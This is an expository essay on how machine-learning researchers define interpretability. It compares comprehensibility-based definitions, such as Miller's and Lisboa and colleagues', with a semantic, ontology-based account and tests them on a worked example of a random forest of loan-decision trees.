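# What interpretability means in machine learning: human comprehensibility or reference to an ontology

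## What is being defined, and why is there no agreed definition?

In machine learning, a model is interpretable when people can make sense of what it does. Doctors, judges, lenders and the engineers who build the models all ask for interpretability, and many technical papers propose ways to achieve it. Yet the field has no agreed definition of the word, as Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) complain in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Some of the disagreement is merely verbal, but people with different definitions can also disagree about whether the same model is interpretable at all.

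### Models and black boxes

A trained model is a function that takes inputs, typically numbers that describe a case (a patient's age, the brightness of each pixel in a scan), and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a probability. Its parameters determine how it computes the output from the inputs. A training procedure adjusts these parameters over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. A linear model gives each input one weight and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the x's are the inputs and the w's and b are the parameters. A deep neural network has many layers of such sums, with a further transformation between the layers, and a large one has billions of parameters.

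Some models are sets of rules rather than sums. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example with three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data. Rudin compares the model with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions on parole and bail. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its workings are proprietary. She reports that the two predict equally well.

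Researchers call a model a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot tell what happens in between. Rudin points out that this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. An owner can end the secrecy by publishing the formula, but publishing every parameter of a deep network would only give readers an enormous list of numbers. The complicated kind of black box makes people ask what it would mean to understand a model.

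### Built in, or added afterwards

An engineer can choose, before training, a kind of model that a person will be able to follow, such as a short list of rules. This is ante-hoc understanding, also called transparency, model-based interpretability or interpretability by design. Alternatively, the engineer can train whatever model predicts best and then apply a second method to understand it, which is post-hoc understanding. One common post-hoc method produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels in an image that mattered for the network's output. Another fits a simpler model that imitates the original model's outputs.

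Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, argue that constraining the form of a model leaves fewer models to choose from and so can reduce predictive accuracy. Post-hoc methods leave the predictions unchanged but may describe the model badly. Rudin agrees that post-hoc methods have this problem, but disputes that constraining the model reduces accuracy. She reports that in her work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and the real gains came from being able to interpret the results and correct the data.

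Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be an equivalent model and could replace it, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different features. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation that uses race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, and a defendant who read it would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Even a faithful explanation is not always informative. Rudin shows that saliency maps for one image of a dog look essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

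Whether post-hoc explanations count as interpretability greatly affects what a definition covers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses the human brain as an example. People can explain their decisions in words afterward, but nobody can follow the mechanism by which the brain reached them. Human decision-makers are therefore interpretable if post-hoc explanations are enough, and black boxes otherwise.

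### The definitions on offer

Complaints about the lack of an agreed definition predate deep learning. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) report that Kodratoff called the concept ill-defined in 1994 and urged academia and industry to find "objective definitions of what comprehensibility is". Fürnkranz and his colleagues thought not much had changed in the twenty-five years since.

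Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) probably give the most familiar wording, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Starting from the dictionary, they define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person, or at least to present it in "understandable terms". They admit that a formal definition of "explanation" remains elusive. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) adopts their wording and tries to fill this gap by proposing that explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or something that can be turned into them.

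Biran and Cotton's 2017 survey of explanation in machine learning instead defines interpretability by whether a human can understand the system's operations. Later papers report their definition differently. In the table of definitions in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022), Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues say that Biran and Cotton allow this understanding to come either from introspection or from an explanation the system produces. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) attributes a stricter definition to them, in which interpretability concerns only the model's internal operations and a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller credits them with a third definition, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, which concerns individual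 decisions rather than the system's operations.

Lipton declines to give interpretability one definition because, he argues, the word covers several distinct ideas. These include post-hoc explanation and three kinds of transparency, and a model may have any of them without the others. Simulatability means that a person can take the model's inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.

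Rudin holds that there can be no all-purpose definition because what counts as interpretable depends on the domain. She describes the usual case, in which the designers have constrained the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. For example, they may require that a predicted risk never fall when a certain measurement rises. Murdoch and colleagues define an activity rather than a property. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about the relationships in data, where knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its chosen problem. They mean knowledge about the world as much as about the model.

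Other proposals differ on whether interpretability refers to a specialist's understanding or a layperson's. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) calls a system interpretable when users can analyse its mechanisms mathematically, and reserves "comprehensible" for systems that emit symbols from which users can build an explanation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise uses "interpretability", in its narrower sense, for understanding by theorists and "explainability" for understanding by ordinary people. NIST (2021), the American standards institute, defines interpretation as relating a model's output to the system's purpose and to the goals and values of its end users.

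Even researchers who survey the terminology have trouble classifying how others use it. Graziani and colleagues divide authors into those who treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and those who distinguish them, but their article places Lipton in both groups.

### Why the definitions do not converge

There is no agreed definition partly because of why people want interpretability. Lipton observes that they ask for it when the score optimised in training doesn't capture what they care about in use. He retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risks. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that people ask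 for explanations when nobody has fully specified the problem, which they call incompleteness. They add that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because long use has tested them well enough.

In different cases, the formal score may miss safety, fairness, or a causal relationship that a scientist hopes to find. The kind of understanding that would help depends on what the score misses and who the audience is. Murdoch and colleagues write that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different, though mutually consistent, interpretation of the same genomic model.

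One user can also want several things from the same model. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Anybody can follow and apply it, so in that sense it is perfectly interpretable, but it fits nothing known about weather. They treat agreement with prior knowledge and usefulness for the purpose at hand as further aspects of interpretability, while other authors would call them separate properties.

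### What a definition is for

A definition of interpretability might serve any of four purposes, and a wording that serves one well may not help with the others.

Definitions of interpretability disagree about which models qualify. Lipton suggests that a sufficiently deep decision tree, which answers by asking a long series of yes-or-no questions about a case, may be less transparent than a compact neural network because no one can hold the tree in mind. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* counts the same tree as interpretable, provided that its inputs are. Even for a single model, the answer can depend on the sense of the word. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton writes that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, perhaps in the sense of coming with verbal explanations, and decidedly not in the sense of explaining what it depends on in the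 world. He adds that the answers are nearly the reverse for a human decision-maker.

A second purpose of a definition is to make interpretability measurable. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers tended either to infer that a system must be interpretable because it was useful, or to declare a whole class of models interpretable and then optimise within it. They thought both approaches relied on researchers knowing interpretability when they see it. Neither approach provides a way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples that the model compares with new cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a graded set of evaluations, some of which involve human participants.

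Barbiero and colleagues care most about design, and they object that engineers cannot act on earlier definitions. For example, defining a method as interpretable if a user can predict its results gives an engineer a way to examine a finished model, but very little guidance on how to build the next one. Rudin's constraints do provide instructions for building a model, but the instructions differ in each domain.

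Finally, a definition may have to support a legal duty. European data-protection law includes a provision often called a right to explanation, though Lipton notes that scholars dispute whether it amounts to one. He argues that if people are to contest automated decisions, explanations must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offer some way to challenge those claims. Lawyers and engineers may not notice that they define a term differently. According to Graziani and colleagues, "transparent" in EU legislation means giving meaningful information about the underlying logic, while developers take it to mean that someone can decompose the system and simulate it. In their car analogy, the engineer thinks of pistons, while the legislator thinks of whether the driver has been told how to start, steer and stop. A bank that disclosed every weight in its credit model might satisfy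 the engineer's definition without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision.

### Symbols, referents and ontologies

Most of these definitions use the word "understand" or a close synonym. Another approach starts from what the parts of a model stand for, and explaining it requires a few terms.

A symbol is anything that stands for something else, such as the word "loan", a column heading like "age", or a label on one unit of a network. Its referent is the thing, property or relation in the world that it stands for. Barbiero and colleagues use the word "red" to explain the link. People can convey the idea by using the word or by pointing at something red. This works because they agree on which things the word refers to and which word to use for those things. The particular word does not matter, so a Latin speaker can convey the same idea by calling the same objects "rubrum".

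"Ontology" has two senses, and writers on computing readily switch between them. In the philosophical sense, a person's or field's ontology is the kinds of things and relations that they take to exist. A cardiologist's includes valves, arrhythmias and causal relations between conditions, while a loan officer's includes borrowers, debts and defaults. In the computing sense, an ontology is a formal, machine-readable document that lists such kinds and states how they relate, for instance that every arrhythmia is a heart disorder. People had ontologies in the first sense long before anyone wrote one in the second, and a file may list thousands of kinds that a given reader has never heard of.

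A person can follow a model's arithmetic without knowing what it is about. If a linear model's three inputs, "age", "debt ratio" and "late payments", are renamed x₁, x₂ and x₃, the arithmetic stays the same, and anyone who could work out the output before still can. But a reader who sees only the renamed version has no idea what the calculation is about. Lipton's decomposability accounts for this loss, since it rules out models with anonymous inputs, but simulatability alone does not. The question here is what the symbols mean to the person reading them. Whether the model understands anything is a separate question, and Lipton doubts that any interpretation technique could show that a model trained on loan records understands what a loan is.

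Two rival accounts of interpretability reflect this difference. The comprehensibility account, which includes Miller's definition, holds that a model is interpretable to the degree that people can understand it or its decisions. The semantic account holds that a model is interpretable when its terms refer to things that are meaningful to the person or group for whom it is supposed to be interpretable.

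## What do Miller and Lisboa say interpretability is?

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes interpretability as the degree to which humans can comprehend a black-box model or decision. It cites Tim Miller, then a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, and a 2013 paper by Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University. In *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* (2023), Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues gave a fuller definition that differs from Miller's in almost every part. The phrase "model or decision" obscures one difference, which is that Miller's definition concerns why a model made a particular decision, while the 2023 definition concerns how a model makes decisions in general.

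### Understanding the cause of a decision

Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a ...". He credits this definition to Biran and Cotton, but Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, reports that Miller adapted it from theirs, which concerned a system's operations rather than the cause of a decision. If Rogha is right, Miller also changed interpretability from a yes-or-no property to a matter of degree.

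An explanation is only one way for the observer to reach this understanding. Miller also mentions introspection and systems whose decisions are inherently easier to understand. Since his definition doesn't depend on how the observer came to understand, he can treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. He distinguishes both from justification, which shows why a decision was good without necessarily showing how the system reached it. A bank might justify refusing a loan by showing that the applicant later defaulted on another loan, but nobody would learn from this why the model had refused.

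The word "cause" has a fairly exact meaning here. Miller finds some form of the counterfactual view in most theories of causation. On this view, a cigarette caused a fire if there would have been no fire without it. He recommends Halpern and Pearl's formal version to AI researchers. In their version, a set of facts caused an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred had the facts been different in some way, and the set contains nothing irrelevant. Anyone who can run a classifier can look for such causes by changing an input and running it again, but the definition gives no comparable test for "understand".

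Miller defines interpretability as a matter of degree, so his definition allows comparisons. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) adopts the definition and adds that one model is more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand. This rule doesn't rank two models when each is easier to understand on some cases. For example, a list of rules might make decisions on ordinary loan applications very easy to follow and decisions on unusual ones hard, while a linear model's decisions are moderately easy to follow on all of them.

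### What people want from an explanation

Most of Miller's article reviews what philosophers and psychologists have found about explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than some other event, which Miller calls the foil.

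Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Suppose it labels a picture as a beetle. If the user wonders why the label isn't "spider", it is enough to answer that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. That answer doesn't help a user who expected "fly", because in Miller's simple model beetles and flies both have six legs, two wings and no stinger. They differ only in their number of eyes, which is two for a beetle and five for a fly.

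A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one. Miller takes this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), who argued that one can explain a contrast without knowing all the causes of the event. So a user can understand a decision well, by Miller's definition, while knowing very little about the model. The degree of interpretability may also vary with the question, since the same user may understand why the program did not answer "spider" but not why it did not answer "fly".

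Users often leave the foil unstated, so somebody has to guess it. Miller reports Lipton's argument that if "why a beetle?" meant "why a beetle rather than anything else?", a full answer would have to list every cause. Miller suggests asking the user, or inferring the foil from what would have been normal in the situation. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he also cites, hold that people sometimes ask a plain question with no foil, out of curiosity, and want the whole causal chain.

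Miller supports the counterfactual view of causation with an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, who showed people two colliding balls, asked what would have happened without the collision, and tracked their eyes. The participants looked along the path the ball would have taken. But as Miller describes the task, the researchers asked people to imagine the counterfactual, so the result is weaker evidence that people do so unprompted. Two colliding balls are also much simpler than a classifier with thousands of inputs.

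Explanations are also selected. People expect one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number, and biases influence which ones they pick. Explanations are social, because a good explainer takes into account what the listener already believes. And people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause. Miller concludes that printing out the chain of causes inside a model, which he calls causal attribution, does not explain the decision. He thinks it unreasonable, for most AI models, to expect a layperson to interpret such a chain, however well presented.

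Designers can learn a lot from these findings about the form an answer should take, but a person can receive a short, contrastive answer and still misunderstand the decision. Miller allows that a system meant to win people's trust might do better to offer a less likely explanation that they find more convincing. This would not make the system more interpretable by his own definition, because its users would be wrong about what caused the decision.

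### Experts, design and reasonable time

Lisboa and colleagues call a model explainable if experts in the field can comprehend its decision or prediction process after training, using "additional tools and elaborate considerations". They call it interpretable if these experts can comprehend the process easily and "in a reasonable amount of time", using the model's design and their own domain knowledge.

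The two definitions therefore differ on post-hoc methods. If a saliency map helps a radiologist see why a network classified a scan as cancerous, the network has become more interpretable in Miller's sense. For Lisboa and colleagues, it is at best explainable, because interpretability has to come from the design. They add that information should be clear all the way from input to prediction. Miller's definition doesn't require this clarity, and a good answer to one contrastive question wouldn't give it to an observer.

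The definitions also concern different people. Miller's observer can be anyone, though he is mostly concerned with laypeople. He warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a lay user. Lisboa and colleagues mention only domain experts, whose knowledge is part of what makes the model comprehensible. Under their definition, a risk model could be interpretable because cardiologists follow it easily, even if none of their patients do. Under Miller's, the same model would have a high degree of interpretability for the cardiologists and a low degree for the patients.

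Unlike Miller, Lisboa and colleagues set a time limit. Lipton's simulatability also has one, but he requires a person to step through every calculation. Lisboa and colleagues instead require comprehension of the process, and they do not say what an expert must be able to do to show that comprehension.

Interpretability comes in degrees in their article, as do the words "easily" and "reasonable" in their definition, although the definition sounds like a yes-or-no test. They write that decision trees become difficult to interpret as they grow, and that a random forest, which combines many trees, is no longer interpretable because it contains too many rules. They place self-explaining neural networks, which behave like a linear model around each individual case but not overall, between the two categories. To find where interpretability ends, a reader would have to decide what counts as easy.

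### The legal motive

Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2021) first used the same title for a conference tutorial. The tutorial's abstract mentions the coming regulations, but presents post-hoc and ante-hoc methods as ways to address the problems of interpretability and explainability. The 2023 article's abstract presents the same methods as ways "to address regulatory restrictions". Lisboa and colleagues hold that the burden of making a model transparent has to be proportionate to its value for the user, and that the applicable law should determine what is proportionate. They also expect the need for interpretability to grow with liability for the model's decisions.

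This probably explains why they define interpretability in terms of experts. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, would require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. "Users" meant the people who make decisions with the system, and Lisboa and colleagues note that the draft did not oblige them to explain those decisions to the people affected. They also cite the doctrine of the learned intermediary, which lawyers often apply to liability in healthcare. Under this doctrine, a doctor who uses an algorithm has to understand it well enough to know when to use it and to inform others of the risks. Such a doctor needs roughly the understanding their definition describes, which covers the whole process and is gained in the time available with the help of medical knowledge.

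Other parts of the law concern people who are not experts. Lisboa and colleagues observe that regulation seems to centre on the data subject, such as an applicant refused a loan by a bank. They suggest that the gold standard for this person, and for an auditor, is some form of counterfactual explanation, though their definition of an interpretable model doesn't mention the applicant. Counterfactual explanation is close to what Miller recommends, since a refused applicant wants to know why the bank said no rather than yes.

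The law does not clearly favour interpretable models over explainable ones either. Lisboa and colleagues report an argument by Doshi-Velez and co-authors that explanation in the legal sense should focus on how much each attribute of a person affected the decision. They infer that lawyers should prefer post-hoc explanation, which can provide this separately from the model. But the draft AI Act seemed to them to favour ante-hoc models. They conclude that most regulation is not specific enough to settle the matter, and propose generalised additive models as a compromise. Such a model adds up several curves, each depending on only one or two inputs, so an expert can inspect every curve, yet the model captures more than a linear one.

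### The three Cs

A regulator or engineer applying the definition needs something to check. Lisboa and colleagues list properties they describe as measurable, grouped under correctness, completeness and comprehensibility. They took most of these properties from earlier frameworks, so the list applies to post-hoc explanations as well as to interpretable models.

Correctness concerns whether an explanation is true to the model. Here f(x) is the model's prediction on a case x, and φ₁, …, φ_d are the parts of the explanation, such as the contribution of each input. There are five criteria.

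- *Sensitivity*: if two cases differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must appear in the explanation of at least one of them. A feature that the model never uses must get an importance of zero. Rudin's example of an explanation that mentions race, for a model that does not use race, would fail this test.
- *Stability*: similar cases should have similar explanations, and training the model again from a different starting point should not change them.
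- *Fidelity*: one should be able to rebuild the prediction from the explanation, so that as far as possible f(x) = g(φ₁, …, φ_d) for some function g.
- *Diversity*: the parts of the explanation should not overlap.
- *Continuity*: around every case x₀ there is a region in which ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ for some number L. Within that region, the prediction cannot change much while the explanation stays almost the same.

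Completeness has only two values, global for an explanation that holds for all possible inputs and local for one that holds only in a limited region. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a local explanation may mislead a person who doesn't know where it stops being accurate, a risk this criterion doesn't capture. They also describe a trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how many cases it covers and how accurate it is. These properties correspond closely to the three Cs, so improving a post-hoc explanation on one of them may well make it worse on another.

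Comprehensibility is supposed to capture how quickly and easily the end user can grasp an explanation. Lisboa and colleagues divide it into grounding, sparsity (which they also call compactness) and efficiency. Grounding is how far the parts of the explanation form representations that are typical of a class and have "human-understandable interpretations". For example, a classifier could compare each new X-ray with a stored, typical X-ray of every disease. Sparsity means that the explanation contains as few parts as possible, for instance few highlighted pixels. Efficiency is how immediate and usable the human-understandable interpretations are.

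They then rate twelve classes of methods on these criteria. The table below merges the post-hoc methods that received identical ratings and leaves out the ratings of predictive performance.

| Method | Type | Correctness criteria not met | Coverage | Grounding | Sparsity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (including saliency maps), counterfactuals, activation maximisation | Post-hoc | Diversity | Local | Yes | No | Yes |
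| Rule extraction | Post-hoc | Stability, continuity | Local | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metric learning | Post-hoc | Fidelity, diversity | Local | No | No | Yes |
| Linear models | Ante-hoc | Diversity | Global | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision trees | Ante-hoc | Continuity | Local | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bayesian models | Ante-hoc | Diversity | Global | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype methods | Ante-hoc | Diversity | Local | Yes | Yes | Yes |
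| Generalised additive models | Ante-hoc | None | Global | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary fuzzy models | Ante-hoc | Diversity | Local | Yes | No | No |

Lisboa and colleagues based the ratings on their own experience, not on measurements, and assumed the best case for each method. They say they follow application-grounded evaluation, which in principle involves experiments with end users, but they report no such experiments and leave them for later. Miller's warning about experts who judge on behalf of users applies to these ratings.

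Some of the ratings also fit badly with the article's own definitions. Lisboa and colleagues define interpretable models as those that experts comprehend easily and explainable models as those that take elaborate consideration, yet they fail linear models and generalised additive models on efficiency and pass saliency maps. They rate feature attribution and linear models as grounded, but comment that neither provides representations of a class, which grounding is meant to assess. They also write that only generalised additive models and prototype methods fulfil all the quantitative properties, but the table in the accepted manuscript shows prototype methods without diversity.

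### Do the criteria define comprehension?

Renaming the inputs of the linear loan model from "age", "debt ratio" and "late payments" to x₁, x₂ and x₃ does not change its predictions or the contribution of each input, so all five correctness criteria give the same result as before. The explanation also remains global, with three parts. However, the reader no longer knows what the model is about. Only grounding and efficiency can reflect this loss, the latter because it presupposes human-understandable interpretations.

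Correctness and completeness describe how an explanation relates to the model, and one could check them without involving a person, so they don't explain what it is to comprehend a model. Sparsity is a stand-in for comprehension. It is easy to measure and probably helps, but an explanation with three meaningless parts is as sparse as one with three familiar parts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, suggests that researchers use such substitutes because comprehensibility is difficult to quantify, so they normally tie it to the complexity of the model.

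Grounding comes closest to giving the word a meaning, because it concerns what each part of an explanation stands for rather than the whole process. But its definition uses the term "human-understandable", and Lisboa and colleagues do not say how to establish that an interpretation is understandable, or to which humans. This may leave the comprehensibility account without a definition of its key term.

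The 2019 survey traces comprehensibility to an older, more specific formulation by Michalski, who required a learning program to produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce after observing the same things. One could test this by asking an expert to write such a description and comparing the two. Lisboa and colleagues list as their first minimum requirement that a method should represent what it has learned in a human-understandable way. This repeats the survey's definition of comprehensibility almost word for word but leaves out Michalski's comparison with the expert.

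## Is "comprehensible" left undefined?

The comprehensibility account seems open to the objection that it defines one unclear word with another. No published critic appears to have raised this against Miller and Lisboa by name, and Mittelstadt and colleagues, who cite the two together, state the definition without criticising it. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from criticisms of similar definitions.

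1. A model is interpretable to the degree that people can comprehend it or its decisions.
2. Those who hold this view explain "comprehend" only by near-synonyms, such as "understand", "make sense of" and "human-understandable".
3. These near-synonyms don't help people who disagree about whether anyone comprehends a particular model.
4. So when people disagree about whether a model is interpretable, the definition cannot settle the matter.

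The argument assumes that a definition should help with disputed cases. This assumption seems fair, because nobody needs a definition to see that three short rules are easier to follow than a deep network.

The closest published version comes from Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of what philosophers have written about interpretability. Citing the philosophers Krishnan and Páez, they argue that Gilpin and co-authors' definition, which requires that humans can understand a system's operations, "does not get us very far" until someone has clarified what understanding is. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that definitions in terms of "understandable terms" rest on the unstated assumption that those terms need no further explanation. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise Miller by name,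 along with several others, but mainly for giving engineers too little guidance, a fault a definition could have even if the meaning of "understand" were perfectly clear.

The argument combines the complaints that the definition is circular, that it is vague, and that it depends on an unspecified person. Each needs a different answer, and considering a single disputed model helps to distinguish them.

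### A forest of readable trees

Suppose a bank trains a random forest of 500 small decision trees on its past loans. Each tree asks three yes-or-no questions about an applicant, such as whether the debt ratio is above 40%, and ends in one of eight estimates of the risk of default. The bank averages the 500 estimates and refuses the loan if the average is too high. Any clerk can read one tree in about five seconds. Following an application through all 500 would take her about forty minutes and leave her with 500 numbers and no obvious reason for the decision.

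Lisboa and colleagues would say that the forest is not interpretable, because it contains too many rules. Miller's definition is more lenient. An applicant who learned that the bank would have approved her loan if her debt ratio had been 35% instead of 45% would understand a cause of the refusal. But Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, cites both Lisboa and Miller for a stricter requirement, that a model is fully interpretable only if a human can understand "the full set of causes of a given output". The applicant doesn't understand all of them, though Miller's review found that people rarely want more than one or two causes.

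Mittelstadt also names the two ways of looking at the forest. A model is holistically interpretable if one person can follow the entire logic behind all its possible outputs, and modularly interpretable if people can understand a particular segment of it, such as the splits in a tree. The forest is modularly but not holistically interpretable. These terms describe the disagreement well, but people who accept them can still disagree about whether the forest is interpretable without qualification.

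Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility, so we can't replace comprehension with the easier test of whether people can inspect the model's parts. People can inspect every part of a very large decision tree, yet they may be unable to say how it behaves. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, also use trees of different sizes to separate transparency from explainability, a term they use only for what produces understanding. The forest supports their point even more clearly, because each of its trees is small and the difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

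Sokol and Vogt's claim that transparency is necessary is less certain, because the refused applicant learned something true about why the bank refused her without seeing any of the trees. The claim is more plausible for comprehending a whole model than for comprehending one decision.

### Is the definition circular?

Researchers in this field tend to define each term using the others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* defines interpretability as the ability to give meaning in understandable terms, and transparency as being understandable without help. It defines understandability as the characteristic of a model that makes a human understand how it works. All three definitions rely on "understand", which the paper doesn't define. Sokol and Flach list seventeen common terms, including "intelligibility", "sensemaking" and "insight", that researchers often use interchangeably without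 saying precisely what they mean.

Some authors deliberately treat the words as synonyms. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) does not distinguish comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability from interpretability, on the grounds that the distinctions serve no practical goal. This sensibly simplifies the vocabulary, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use "comprehensible" to explain "interpretable", because the two words then mean the same thing.

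Strictly speaking, though, a definition is circular only if it leads back to the word it defines. Neither Miller nor Lisboa and colleagues define understanding in terms of interpretability, so their definitions aren't circular. Miller's definition isn't empty either, because it excludes some cases. For example, an applicant who believes a convincing but false story about her refusal does not understand its cause.

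A defender can add that all definitions eventually either rest on undefined terms or become circular. Geometers leave "point" and "line" undefined without any harm to geometry. This answers the complaint about circularity, but it doesn't show that the definition can settle disputes. The axioms of geometry state how points and lines are related, so geometers can prove whether a claim about triangles follows from them. Miller and Lisboa offer nothing comparable for "understand". An undefined word also does no harm if people agree on how to apply it, but they disagree about how to apply "understand" to the forest.

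### What philosophers mean by understanding

The reconstructed argument's second premise would fail if defenders of the account could borrow a worked-out theory of understanding, and such theories exist. According to Beisbart and Räz, many philosophers of science used to regard understanding as a mere psychological by-product of explanation but have since given up that view. Philosophers now distinguish explanatory understanding (understanding why something happened) from objectual understanding (understanding a whole domain of things), which may not require an explanation. Miller's definition requires explanatory understanding. Lisboa and colleagues want experts to comprehend how a model reaches its predictions in general, which is closer to objectual understanding.

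Beisbart and Räz suggest, as Páez did before them, that interpretability concerns objectual understanding, because this includes answers to several types of question. They do not claim that a unified picture would result. They also report that some philosophers, such as de Regt, think that understanding requires abilities as well as knowledge. For example, a physicist who understands a theory can anticipate some of its consequences without working through the full derivation.

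*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) turns these ideas into criteria for particular models. Räz takes understanding a model to involve grasping it, but warns that the word "grasping" leaves the problem unsolved unless it comes with concrete, operational criteria. He finds two proposals in the literature. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that people grasp a representation to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it, or use it to work out what would happen if things were different. De Regt and Dieks hold that people grasp it to the extent that they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. Räz adds that a feeling of understanding is not enough, because it must be possible to teach a person to grasp a model and for others to verify that the person grasps it.

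These criteria help with the forest. A loan officer with a computer can raise an applicant's income, run the forest again and see whether the decision changes. This lets her answer "what if" questions about any applicant, although one might object that she is consulting the forest rather than reasoning about it. Without the computer, she probably cannot say whether a higher income would make up for a higher debt ratio, because the answer depends on how several hundred trees combine. So she grasps the forest on a generous reading of Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's criterion, but hardly at all on de Regt and Dieks's.

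"Comprehend" can therefore be defined in more than one way. Others define it by experiment. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), for instance, favors measuring how accurately people classify new cases after studying a model. But Miller and Lisboa leave the choice of definition to the reader, and whether the forest counts as interpretable depends on that choice. Their definitions do leave "comprehensible" undefined, but they could be completed.

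### Vagueness

One of the bank's trees is easy to follow and 500 are not, but no exact number of trees marks where the forest stops being interpretable. Many useful words are vague in this way. People can use "tall" without knowing the exact height at which someone becomes tall.

Räz answers the worry by treating understanding as a matter of degree. He argues that decision trees are interpretable only when they are small, since a tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly. Because his notion of interpretability is graded, he can say that a tree becomes less interpretable as it grows without having to state how small is small enough. Miller's definition is also graded, so the lack of a cut-off is no objection to it. Lisboa and colleagues do need a cut-off if they want to sort models into interpretable and explainable ones. A regulator could set their time limit at,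 say, ten minutes. Like a speed limit, the number would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could apply it.

Degrees require a scale, however, and Räz's own findings suggest that there may not be a single scale. He compared linear models with decision trees, both of which textbooks describe as interpretable, and concluded that people understand them in different ways. If you know what one more unit of an input does to a linear model's output at one point, you know what it does everywhere. In a tree, you can't infer the prediction in one region from the prediction in another, so you have to start with how the tree divides up the cases and then look at the value it predicts for each region. Räz looked for mathematical properties that would explain why both are interpretable and found none. Only functions that return the same value for every input belong to both classes.

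Räz found the same problem in MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), a method that combines features of linear models and trees. MARS chooses between simpler and more accurate versions of a model, and it counts a version as less simple if it uses more variables or makes more splits. He sees no theoretical justification for weighing one kind of simplicity against the other and regards the choice as a practical one.

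The random forest shows why this matters more than the missing cut-off. Suppose that each of the 500 trees contained only one question, and that the bank recorded ten facts about every applicant. The trees that use the debt ratio would add up to a single curve with steps in it, as would the trees that use income, and likewise for each of the other facts. The bank could replace the trees with ten curves without changing any predictions. The result is a generalised additive model, which Lisboa and colleagues recommend as a compromise. A forest of only fifty trees with three questions each can be much harder to understand, because the effect of income may depend on the debt ratio and other inputs.

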